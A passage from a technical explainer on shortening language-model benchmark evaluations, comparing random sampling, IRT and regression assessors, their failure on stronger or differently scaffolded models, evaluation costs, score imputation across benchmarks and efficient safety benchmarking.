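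Running the same past models again doesn't solve the problem. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated runs reduce the noise in each model's results but don't add new models. They propose using the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, where it is available, instead of just a right-or-wrong mark. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the estimates of the prompts' parameters more than adding the same number of models with only marks. But these probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, and a reasoning model doesn't have a simple one because it works through the problem before answering.

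Evidence for choosing prompts by IRT is also mixed. In *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), neither of two IRT-based selection rules reliably beat random selection of the same number of prompts at recovering the full ranking of models.

An IRT ability also differs from a benchmark score. *Position* (2025) notes that two models with the same accuracy can get different abilities if they fail on prompts with different discrimination. For example, if two prompts have difficulty 0 but discriminations of 2 and 0.5, a model that passes only the first has an estimated ability of about 0.86, and a model that passes only the second has about −0.86, although both got half of the prompts right. Getting a score therefore requires converting the ability into predicted chances of passing the prompts and averaging them, as p-IRT does, and that average can be biased. Using the predicted chances in the corrected estimate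 removes the bias if the sample is random, so a poorly fitting IRT model then makes the score less precise but does not systematically raise or lower it.

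## When the new model differs from the past models

An assessor learns from past models how correct answers to some questions predict correct answers to others. Its predictions for a new model are accurate only if the same relationships hold for that model. They may not hold if the new model is stronger than the past models or was trained differently.

Suppose no past model has passed any of the hardest 30% of a benchmark's prompts. An assessor trained on these results will predict that every model fails those prompts. If a new model passes 80% of them and 95% of the rest, its true score is 90.5%, but the average prediction will be about 66.5%. A plain random sample doesn't have this problem, because about 30 of every 100 sampled prompts will be hard and the model will pass about 24 of them.

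The new model's results on the reference prompts don't necessarily help. A linear regression gives no weight to a reference prompt that every past model failed, because a result that never varies can't explain differences between models. Passing that prompt therefore doesn't raise the new model's predicted score. XGBoost can't extrapolate either. A new model that passes 98 of the 100 reference prompts ends up in the same branches of the trees as the strongest past models, so XGBoost predicts similar results for it.

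A model of ordinary strength can also differ from past models. If a developer trains a small model heavily on mathematics, the assessor will overestimate its results in history, because past models that were good at one subject were usually good at the other.

IRT handles stronger models better, because a higher estimated ability raises the predicted chance of success on every prompt, including those that most past models failed. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well a single ability describes progress between generations of models. It used the results of 66 models on 1,055 programming problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard before any model attempted them. Each model's ability was estimated from the easy and medium problems, then used to predict its results on the hard ones. Models released from September 2024 onwards, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning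 model, solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with the 18% predicted from their ability. Since a third of the problems are hard, this would make a predicted overall score about 2 percentage points too low. This error is small, but it was measured on only one coding benchmark.

### When nearly all the reference answers are right

A very strong model passes almost every reference prompt, so its list of marks contains little information. The table shows how often a model with 97% accuracy and one with 99% accuracy would make a given number of mistakes on 100 random prompts:

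| Wrong answers | 97% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 37% |
| 1 | 15% | 37% |
| 2 | 23% | 18% |
| 3 | 23% | 6% |
| 4 or more | 35% | 2% |

The first model fails three times as often as the second. But if their mistakes are independent, the first model will do at least as well as the second on the 100 prompts about 22% of the time.

More than a third of the time, the better model makes no mistakes. Its marks are then identical to those of every other model with a perfect result, so the assessor makes the same predictions for all of them. Multiplying similarities by results doesn't help, because the results are all 1 and leave the similarities unchanged.

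By the IRT formula for information, 100 prompts that a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly reveal only as much about its ability as 12 equally discriminating prompts that it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the chance is 99%, the 100 prompts are equivalent to 4.

The estimated benchmark score doesn't get worse in the same way. With a plain sample of 100 prompts, the standard error is 4.6 points for a model with 70% accuracy, but only 1.7 points at 97% and 1.0 at 99%. An error of 1 or 2 points is still large when estimating how often a model fails. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that models with indistinguishable accuracy on standard benchmarks can have substantially different failure rates.

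Reference sets become too easy as models improve. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found that a substantial proportion of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions were very easy for 72 models released after June 2024. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed reference set only for models within the ability range of past models. For a model outside that range, it generates new prompts near the limit of what the model can do and places them on the existing difficulty scale.

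### Predicting the best models from weaker ones

Zhang and colleagues tested their 11 methods on stronger models as well as similar ones. For each of the 19 benchmarks, they ranked the models by their full scores and used the bottom half as past models and the top 30% as new ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points for eight of the methods. The first column of results repeats the errors from the random split, where the new models resembled the past ones.

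| Method | Similar models, 50 prompts | Stronger models, 50 prompts | Stronger models, 100 prompts | Stronger models, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Corrected estimate | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Prompts and regression optimized together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets with ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
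| Random set with ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 | 15.3 | 14.6 |

When the new models were stronger than the past models, the best of 10,000 random sets was less accurate than a plain sample on every benchmark, though it had been the most accurate method for similar models. More prompts hardly helped the regressions. Using four times as many reduced the error of ridge regression on a random set only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, so most of the error is a bias in what the regression learned from weak models. The IRT methods were much less affected, probably because they can estimate an ability higher than that of any past model.

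Zhang and colleagues tested ridge regression on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. When the past models covered the whole range of accuracy, the regression had less than half the error of a plain sample. They then used only past models with an accuracy below 80%. The regression still did better than a plain sample for new models below 80%, but its predictions became much worse for new models above 80%.

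The corrected estimate was the only method that still beat a plain sample on average, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. With 50 prompts it reduced the error by 12.6%, about as much as running 65 prompts instead of 50 would. With 200 prompts it reduced the error by only 2.3%. The estimate is still unbiased here, but weak models' results don't predict a strong model's mistakes well, so the assessor's predictions add little precision.

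Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmark prediction "fails just when it is most needed", when evaluating new models whose capabilities are unknown. Their results clearly support this for the regressions. The corrected estimate doesn't fail in this way, but it offers little advantage over a plain sample.

### Measuring how similar two models are

Zhang and colleagues also measured similarity directly, by how often a new model and a past model pass and fail the same prompts. Two accurate models will often agree by chance, so they subtract the agreement one would expect if the models' results were unrelated:

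$$S = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = v v' + (1-v)(1-v')$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of prompts on which the two models have the same result, and $v$ and $v'$ are their accuracies. A new model's similarity is the average of $S$ over all past models.

Two models that each have an accuracy of 70% would agree on 58% of prompts by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is 0.21/0.42, or 0.5. For models with accuracies of 90% and 60%, chance agreement is also 58%. But they can agree on at most 70% of prompts, because the stronger model passes at least 30% of the prompts that the weaker one fails, so their similarity can't exceed 0.29. A much stronger model counts as dissimilar by this measure even if it passes everything the past models passed.

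Almost every method had larger errors for models that were less similar to the past models. With ridge regression on a random set, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks, which is fairly weak for any single model but consistent. A plain sample did not show this pattern, but the corrected estimate did. On ImageNet, the corrected estimate had a lower average error with 50 images than a plain sample with 100, though the plain sample was more accurate for the least similar models.

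### New families, checkpoints and ablations

Training on the bottom half and testing on the top 30% leaves out the models in between, which evaluators would normally have. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also trained on the bottom 70%. In a separate test, they held out one family of models at a time, such as Meta's Llama models or Alibaba's Qwen models. They used benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, 30 past models and 10% of the prompts. These are the average errors in percentage points:

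| Method | Random split | Bottom 50% to top 30% | Bottom 70% to top 30% | New family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with kernel ridge regression | 1.5 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Corrected estimate | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Plain random sample | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The paper's own method, in the first row, was the least accurate of the four for stronger models, even with no gap between the past and new models. It also put only about 76% of pairs of those models in the right order, compared with 88% for the corrected estimate. But it was still the most accurate for new families, where its error was no larger than in the random split.

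A new model's greater ability reduces an assessor's accuracy much more than its coming from a new developer does. The results for new families are somewhat optimistic, however, because the leaderboard contains many near-copies, and a held-out family may still have had close relatives among the past models.

Pacchiardi and colleagues' generic assessor learned only from weaker OpenAI models, yet it predicted GPT-4's results on familiar kinds of prompt nearly as well as the specific assessors did. This need not contradict the point above, because they measured AUC, which would be the same even if every prediction were 15 points too low.

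Bowyer and colleagues argue that new models are more commonly similar to the past models. A developer may want to test every checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) on dozens of benchmarks. Developers also run ablations, which change one part of a system at a time to compare the results. Neither usually involves a frontier model, and an error of 1.5 points is often small enough to guide the work. This defence of the method is reasonable as long as some past models are at least as strong as the checkpoints are likely to become.

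Even within the usual range, their method tends to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest, which gives a graph of predicted against true scores a slight S shape. One cause is the general pull of regression towards the average. Another is that mRMR tends to select prompts of medium difficulty. A very strong model may pass all of them and a very weak one may fail them all, and the predicted score can't change beyond those points. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using such a set of prompts for models much better or worse than the past ones.

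An assessor that fits the past models well can still predict a different new model poorly. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the typical error for the models used in training was only 0.6 points.

### Changes that act like a new model

Changing how a language model is run can make it behave like a different model. In their survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, Ling and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts, sampling settings, judges and agent software the same in the short and full evaluations.

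Rewording a prompt can change whether a model answers it correctly. *The Wording Effect* (2026) uses a language model to rephrase benchmark problems, checks that the correct answer is unchanged, and separately counts how often the tested model's result flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If the two kinds of flip are equally common, the overall score stays the same, but the marks on the reference prompts change, and the assessor may then misidentify the model as a different one.

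Sampling settings can change which prompts are informative. In one experiment, Bowyer and colleagues used reference prompts chosen from single-attempt results to predict how often a model would solve a programming problem at least once in up to 64 attempts. They point out that a problem of average difficulty when the model gets one attempt may not be so when it gets many.

The evidence is strongest for agents. An agent's results depend on its scaffold, or harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one setting reduced GPT-4o's score on a set of customer-service tasks from 67% to 40%.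 But that test had only 15 tasks, and rerunning another model without any changes moved its score from 73% to 87%.

Scaffolds also change which tasks an agent solves, sometimes without changing its score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed under different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, with a wide margin of error.

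An assessor can account for the scaffold. Ge and colleagues add an ability for the language model to an ability for the scaffold, which lets them predict results for a new pairing of the two, as long as each already appears in the training data. Adding the abilities also implies that a good scaffold helps every model, but *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that the same change of scaffold can help one model and hurt another.

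*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) measured how differences between new and past agents affect score predictions across eight agent benchmarks. When the held-out agent's scaffold could appear in the training data, the best methods explained 90% of the variation in scores. This fell to 65% for agents with a new scaffold and to 71% when predicting later agents from earlier ones. The new scaffolds may not account for the whole drop, because the best methods explained only 54% when a random fifth of the agents was held out. They predicted rankings much more reliably, with rank correlations of at least 0.90 in every test.

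### Leaked reference prompts

A fixed reference set is easy to leak because it is small and evaluators use it for every new model. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70%, but its developer trained it on 20 of the 100 reference prompts. It will probably pass those 20 and about 56 of the other 80, for a total of 76%. The assessor will therefore overestimate the model's accuracy. Correcting the score with the same 100 answers doesn't help, because those answers are the source of the error.

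*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a report that an official agent for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, loads worked examples that overlap with the benchmark's test tasks. That overlap affects a whole test set, so it would inflate the full benchmark score as well as the predicted one. If only the reference prompts leak, the full score remains accurate but the prediction is wrong.

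Keeping the reference set private reduces the risk, although the developer of a commercial model may still see the prompts when evaluators send them. Evaluators can also use prompts published after a model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench, the source of the programming problems in *CurveShift*, makes this possible by recording the date of each contest.

### Checks before relying on a prediction

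Someone who maintains an assessor can check for these problems in the following order:

1. Test it on the newest models that already have full results. Train it only on models released before them, and compare its error with that of a plain sample of the same size. A random split can't replace this test, because it hides the effect of rising ability. If the plain sample does better, there is no reason to use the assessor for benchmark scores.

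2. Run the new model on the reference prompts and measure its similarity to the past models. A model that passes more of them than any past model did is outside the range of the training data. With 100 prompts, the similarity to any one past model is uncertain by about 0.1, so only a clear difference from the usual values is meaningful.

3. Audit the predictions with fresh random prompts that are not in the reference set. With 100 answers and a standard error of 4 points, comparing them with the predictions will usually reveal a bias of 12 points but not one of 3. The same answers also give a corrected score.

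4. Refresh the reference set when recent models pass nearly all of it. Ndzomga suggests choosing tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents solved, and widening the range if there are too few. If the replacements come from the existing response table, the past models don't have to be run again. Entirely new prompts require new runs, which may be impossible for models that their developers have withdrawn. The audit prompts should still be random.

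5. Run the full benchmark if the new model fails any of these checks, or if recent models have made a large jump in ability. The results add a row to the response table, so the next model of similar strength will no longer be outside the range of the past models.

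## What the method saves and when to choose it

Running a new model on 100 prompts instead of 10,000 avoids 99% of the runs. This saves from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands, depending on the model and the tasks. But a random sample of 100 prompts saves just as much, so the reason to choose an assessor is what it adds to those 100 answers.

### What full evaluations cost

In 2022, one model with 176 billion parameters needed 4,200 GPU hours to get through the HELM benchmark collection, as Zhang and colleagues note. For current models, some of the best public figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests new models on its Intelligence Index, a mixture of exam questions and agent tasks. It divides the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks. These are some of its results from June 2026:

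| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 |

In September, Artificial Analysis reported a cost of $3.76 per task for Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting. At that price, 10,000 tasks would cost $37,600 and 100 would cost $376. From the lowest effort setting to the highest, Fable 5.1's output grew from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, while its score rose from 58 to 66.

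Running the full Artificial Analysis index cost roughly $9,900 for Fable 5 and $5,000 for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. In late 2025, *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reported costs of $1,498 for Claude Opus 4.5, $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro and $859 for GPT-5.1. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in the index, so longer tasks may explain part of the increase.

For agents, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) paper reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, which are single attempts by an agent at a task. They covered nine models and nine benchmarks, and the average rollout cost $1.84. A single evaluation can still be expensive, as these figures from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) show:

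| Benchmark | One evaluation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | all the benchmark's assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

These are costs for one run. Repeating the whole HAL programme eight times, to see how consistently the agents succeed, would cost about $320,000.

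The most expensive benchmarks are also the hardest to shorten. PaperBench has only 20 tasks, so a set of 100 reference prompts would be five times as large as the benchmark. Hugging Face reports that evaluators can shrink ordinary benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and preserve rankings, but can shrink agent benchmarks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

### The full account

In their survey of 119 papers, Ling and colleagues give a formula for the total cost of a shortened evaluation over $K$ new models:

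$$C = C_{\text{build}} + C_{\text{refresh}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_{\text{run},k}$$

Building an assessor requires collecting and grading past models' answers, computing prompt features and training the assessor. Embedding 10,000 prompts takes 10,000 short calls to an embedding network. Rating them on 18 demand scales takes 180,000 calls to a large model, compared with 300,000 answers from 30 past models. These features can be reused for every later model.

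Each new model then requires 100 reference runs, their grading and any audit with fresh prompts. Most of the work of refreshing the table is running some new models in full, to keep it current as models improve.

Running fewer prompts also reduces the cost of grading. This is almost zero when a program can compare an answer with the key, but it can also be the largest expense. PaperBench uses a language model to check each attempt to replicate a paper against detailed criteria. Grading attempts at all 20 papers costs $1,320 with the small o3-mini model as judge. With the larger o1, it would cost about $16,600, roughly twice the $8,000 in model fees for the agent's work.

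Ling and colleagues recommend reporting model calls, judge calls, human reviews and waiting time separately, because a method may reduce one without reducing the others. Active testing, for example, usually saves human reviews but not model calls.

### When a response table pays for itself

Suppose an evaluator has a benchmark of 10,000 prompts and no past results. Running 30 past models on the full benchmark requires 300,000 answers. Each new model then needs 100 answers instead of 10,000, which saves 9,900. The total saved first exceeds the initial 300,000 with the 31st new model, when it reaches 306,900.

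Checks and updates delay the break-even point only a little. If the evaluator audits each prediction with 100 more answers and runs every tenth new model in full, it takes 34 new models to save as many answers as the table required.

Where item-level records already exist, the savings begin with the first new model. But the records stay useful only if someone keeps paying for full runs of strong models, and Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, for instance, has paused adding new models.

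Counting answers also ignores price differences between models. If the past models cost an average of $0.40 per task (an invented figure) and each new one costs $3.76 per task, the table costs $120,000 and each new model saves about $37,000. The total savings then exceed the cost of the table at the fourth new model. However, cheap past models are often weak, and an assessor trained on weak models may predict a strong model's results badly.

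All of these figures compare the assessor with a full run, but a plain random sample of 100 prompts saves the same 9,900 answers and needs no table. For estimating a benchmark score, the assessor saves only the extra answers that a plain sample would need to be equally precise. With an AUC of 0.7, that is about 11 answers per new model, so an evaluator would have to test more than 27,000 new models to save as many answers as a table of 300,000 requires. Predictions from past results on the same prompts can make 100 answers about as precise as a plain sample of 200, which lowers the figure to about 3,000 new models. Few evaluators should therefore build a response table just to get more precise scores.

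### Choosing by purpose

For one benchmark score, a plain random sample is a sensible default, and doubling it from 100 to 200 prompts usually takes less work than building a table. If a table already exists, regression on the reference marks is more accurate when the new model resembles the past ones, while the corrected estimate is safer when the new model may be stronger.

Models being ranked should all answer the same randomly chosen prompts. The closer their accuracies, the more prompts are needed. With accuracies near 70% and a correlation of 0.4 between two models' marks, a gap of 10 points exceeds its 95% margin of error after about 100 shared prompts, while a gap of 2 points takes about 2,400. It therefore makes sense to start with a small sample and run more prompts only on the models that are still too close to rank.

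Predicting success on prompts that no model has answered requires prompt features, and a plain sample can't do it. The main alternative to the generic assessor here is a specific assessor, which needs about 3,000 graded answers from each new model instead of 100. The generic assessor's table has to cover only those 3,000 training prompts, so filling it for 30 past models takes 90,000 answers. The generic assessor saves 2,900 answers per new model, so it needs fewer answers in total from the 32nd new model onward. A company choosing between three models would do better to train three specific assessors, which takes 9,000 answers in total and gives slightly more accurate predictions on familiar kinds of prompt.

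When an assessor rejects or routes users' prompts, the savings grow with every request. At the June prices, sending 60% of tasks to DeepSeek V4 Pro and the rest to Claude Opus 4.8 would cost an average of $0.74 per task, compared with $1.78 for Opus alone. This would save about $1.04 million over a million tasks, while collecting 3,000 graded answers from each model would cost about $5,500.

This calculation assumes that the assessor can find 600,000 tasks that the cheaper model will do well enough. With an AUC near 0.7, the number it can safely assign to that model may be far smaller. When a program can check the results, as with code that has tests, a simple alternative is to run the cheap model on every task and send only its failures to the expensive one. If the cheap model fails 40% of the tasks, the average cost is $0.75, almost the same as with perfect routing. Predicting in advance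 is worth more when answers are hard to check, when a failed attempt does harm, or when the two models' prices are closer.

Developers who track checkpoints have the best reason to use past results. Pythia, an example from Hugging Face, is a set of 16 research models with 154 saved checkpoints each, or 2,464 in total. Running all of them on 10,000 prompts would take 24.6 million answers, while 100 prompts each would take 246,400. The checkpoints also resemble one another, and regression on past results works best when models are similar. With thousands of checkpoints, the added precision could nearly make up for the work of building even a new table of results from scratch. An error of 1 or 2 points still hides small changes from one checkpoint to the next, so developers should confirm important differences with larger samples.

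### What other families of methods need and risk

Ling and colleagues sort the methods for shortening evaluations into six families. The cost levels they give are based on how each family typically works, not on measured averages.

| Family | Information used | Cost to build | Cost per new model | Cost to update | Main risk | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based | a sampling rule or the prompts' content | medium | low | low | chosen prompts don't represent the benchmark | stratified sample or full run |
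| Historical-response | past models' results | high | low | high | past results are outdated or too few | rebuild the table or sample directly |
| Target-conditioned | a cheap first signal from the new model | low | medium | low | the signal is weak | add random graded prompts |
| Cross-benchmark | relationships between benchmarks | high | low | high | the relationships change | run the doubtful benchmarks |
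| Adaptive selection | each new result | medium | medium | medium | selected prompts bias the score | fixed set or full run |
| Sequential stopping | all results so far | medium | variable | medium | near ties or an invalid stopping rule | continue, declare a tie or give no verdict |

Plain random sampling belongs to the content-based family, although it needs almost no preparation. An assessor that uses reference prompts combines prompt content with past results, so, like methods in the historical-response family, it takes substantial resources to build and update. Its use of past models' results allows it to work with only a few answers from the new model.

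Target-conditioned methods choose a new model's remaining prompts based on its answers to the first few. TailoredBench runs the new model on a small shared set of prompts, finds the past models with the most similar answers, and selects more prompts that represent how those models behave. Unlike in an adaptive test, all the remaining prompts can run at once. But if the first few answers match the new model to the wrong past models, both the selection and the final estimate will be worse.

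Sequential stopping saves the most when the result is clear early. However, an ordinary 95% interval is valid for only one look at the data. Someone who checks it after every answer and stops as soon as one model appears to be ahead will declare false winners much more than 5% of the time. "Anytime-valid" intervals account for the repeated checks, but they are wider.

The survey finds no reduction in size that is safe for every benchmark. It notes that researchers often still need full results for formal reports, because they have to compare them with published leaderboards. Shortened evaluations are most useful for screening models and for repeated tests during development.

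### Skipping whole benchmarks

Some cross-benchmark methods skip entire benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores were available, or 23.3%. Their method, BenchPress, fills in the others using overall scores, without any results on individual prompts:

1. Convert each percentage score $s$ to $\ln(s/(100-s))$, which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. A score of 90% becomes 2.2 and a score of 99% becomes 4.6.
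2. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have the same average and spread as those of the other benchmarks.
3. Fit the formula below to the available scores.
4. Convert the predictions back into ordinary scores.

The formula for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\hat x_{mb} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_b + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ shows how far the model is above or below it, and $\beta_b$ does the same for the benchmark. The last two terms are the two factors. Each multiplies a number for the model by a number for the benchmark, which lets the method predict that a model will be better at coding, say, than its general level suggests.

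Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two factors and got worse with more. In the completed table, the first factor represented general ability and affected all 133 benchmarks in the same direction. The second separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and agentic search. They also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in the parts of the table with no gaps. This is weaker evidence because those parts are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, which makes further factors hard to detect.

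With half of each model's scores hidden, the median prediction error was 4.6 points. That is good for such uneven data, since changing the evaluation harness alone can move a score by more than 5 points. The predicted order of two models on a benchmark was right for 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least 5 points apart, and for 83.8% of all pairs.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a median error of 3.93 points using only five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), and 4.55 points using a cheaper set of five. They selected the benchmarks using the same scores on which they measured the error, and they counted the five benchmarks' own scores as predictions with no error, so both figures are optimistic.

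The same counting rule affects BenchPress's test on 27 newly released models, in which it learned only from older models. The median error fell from 9.20 points with one known score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. If a model has 25 published scores and ten are known, ten of the 25 errors are zero by definition, so the median is the third smallest of the 15 real errors. The rule hardly affects the result for one known score, but it makes the predictions from ten look much better than they are.

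BenchPress can also estimate which of its predictions are reliable, based on how much several prediction methods disagree and how many related scores are available. For the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.83 points. An evaluator could accept those and run the benchmarks whose predictions are doubtful. This works for filling in a scorecard, but it can't show which prompts a model fails or whether the model has seen the test data.

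Predicting scores from descriptions would save even more, because nobody would have to run the new model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention that Park and colleagues (2025) use language models to predict scores from text descriptions alone. In their own experiment, they gave GPT-5.5 more information, namely the scores of five similar models on the target benchmark. Its median error was 3.50 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.70 without them. BenchPress, which doesn't use names, had an error of 4.63. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had learned what the benchmarks test, but it may also have memorized published scores, which wouldn't help with a model released after its training.

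### Safety tests and rare failures

Safety benchmarks measure, for example, how often a model refuses harmful requests. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested whether a few prompts can reproduce the rankings from six of them. They counted a safe response as a 1 and an unsafe one as a 0, fitted a two-parameter IRT model and selected prompts adaptively. In each trial they held out ten models and compared the short ranking of those models with the full one. The table shows how many prompts the adaptive method needed for a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation for the same number of random prompts:

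| Benchmark | All prompts | Prompts used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTest | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On AIR-Bench, the method saves 99.9% of the prompts, but 38 random prompts, a saving of 99.3%, already give a correlation of 0.93 without any IRT model. Random selection was as good as the adaptive method on HarmBench and clearly better on SafetyBench, where it reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend IRT mainly for benchmarks that evaluators will use on many models, or where each answer is expensive to obtain or grade. For a single evaluation or a small benchmark, they suggest running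 every prompt.

A ranking shows which of several models is safest, but not whether that model is safe enough. That depends on its failure rate, which may be very low. On the Anthropic Red Team prompts, 67 of the 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. A model that fails on one harmful request in 1,000 will show no failures in 90% of random samples of 100, yet it would fail about 1,000 times in a million requests. If a sample of 100 shows no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Being 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 random prompts without a failure.

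Some of the steps that make a ranking efficient also make rare failures harder to find. When Spagliardi and colleagues chose fixed sets of prompts, they first dropped those on which the earlier models' results hardly varied. This can remove a prompt that all the earlier models refused, even though a new model's failure on it would be important to know about. Scoring every response as either safe or unsafe also gives a mildly inappropriate answer the same weight as a dangerous one.

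An assessor could help evaluators find failures. Suppose a model would fail on 50 of 10,000 prompts, and half of those failures are among the 500 prompts that the assessor rates as riskiest. A random sample of 100 from all the prompts would contain an average of 0.5 failures, while a random 100 from the risky group would contain an average of five. To estimate the overall failure rate, evaluators would then have to weight the results, as in active testing, and include some prompts from outside the group. Those outside prompts are also the only chance of finding a kind of failure that no past model has shown.
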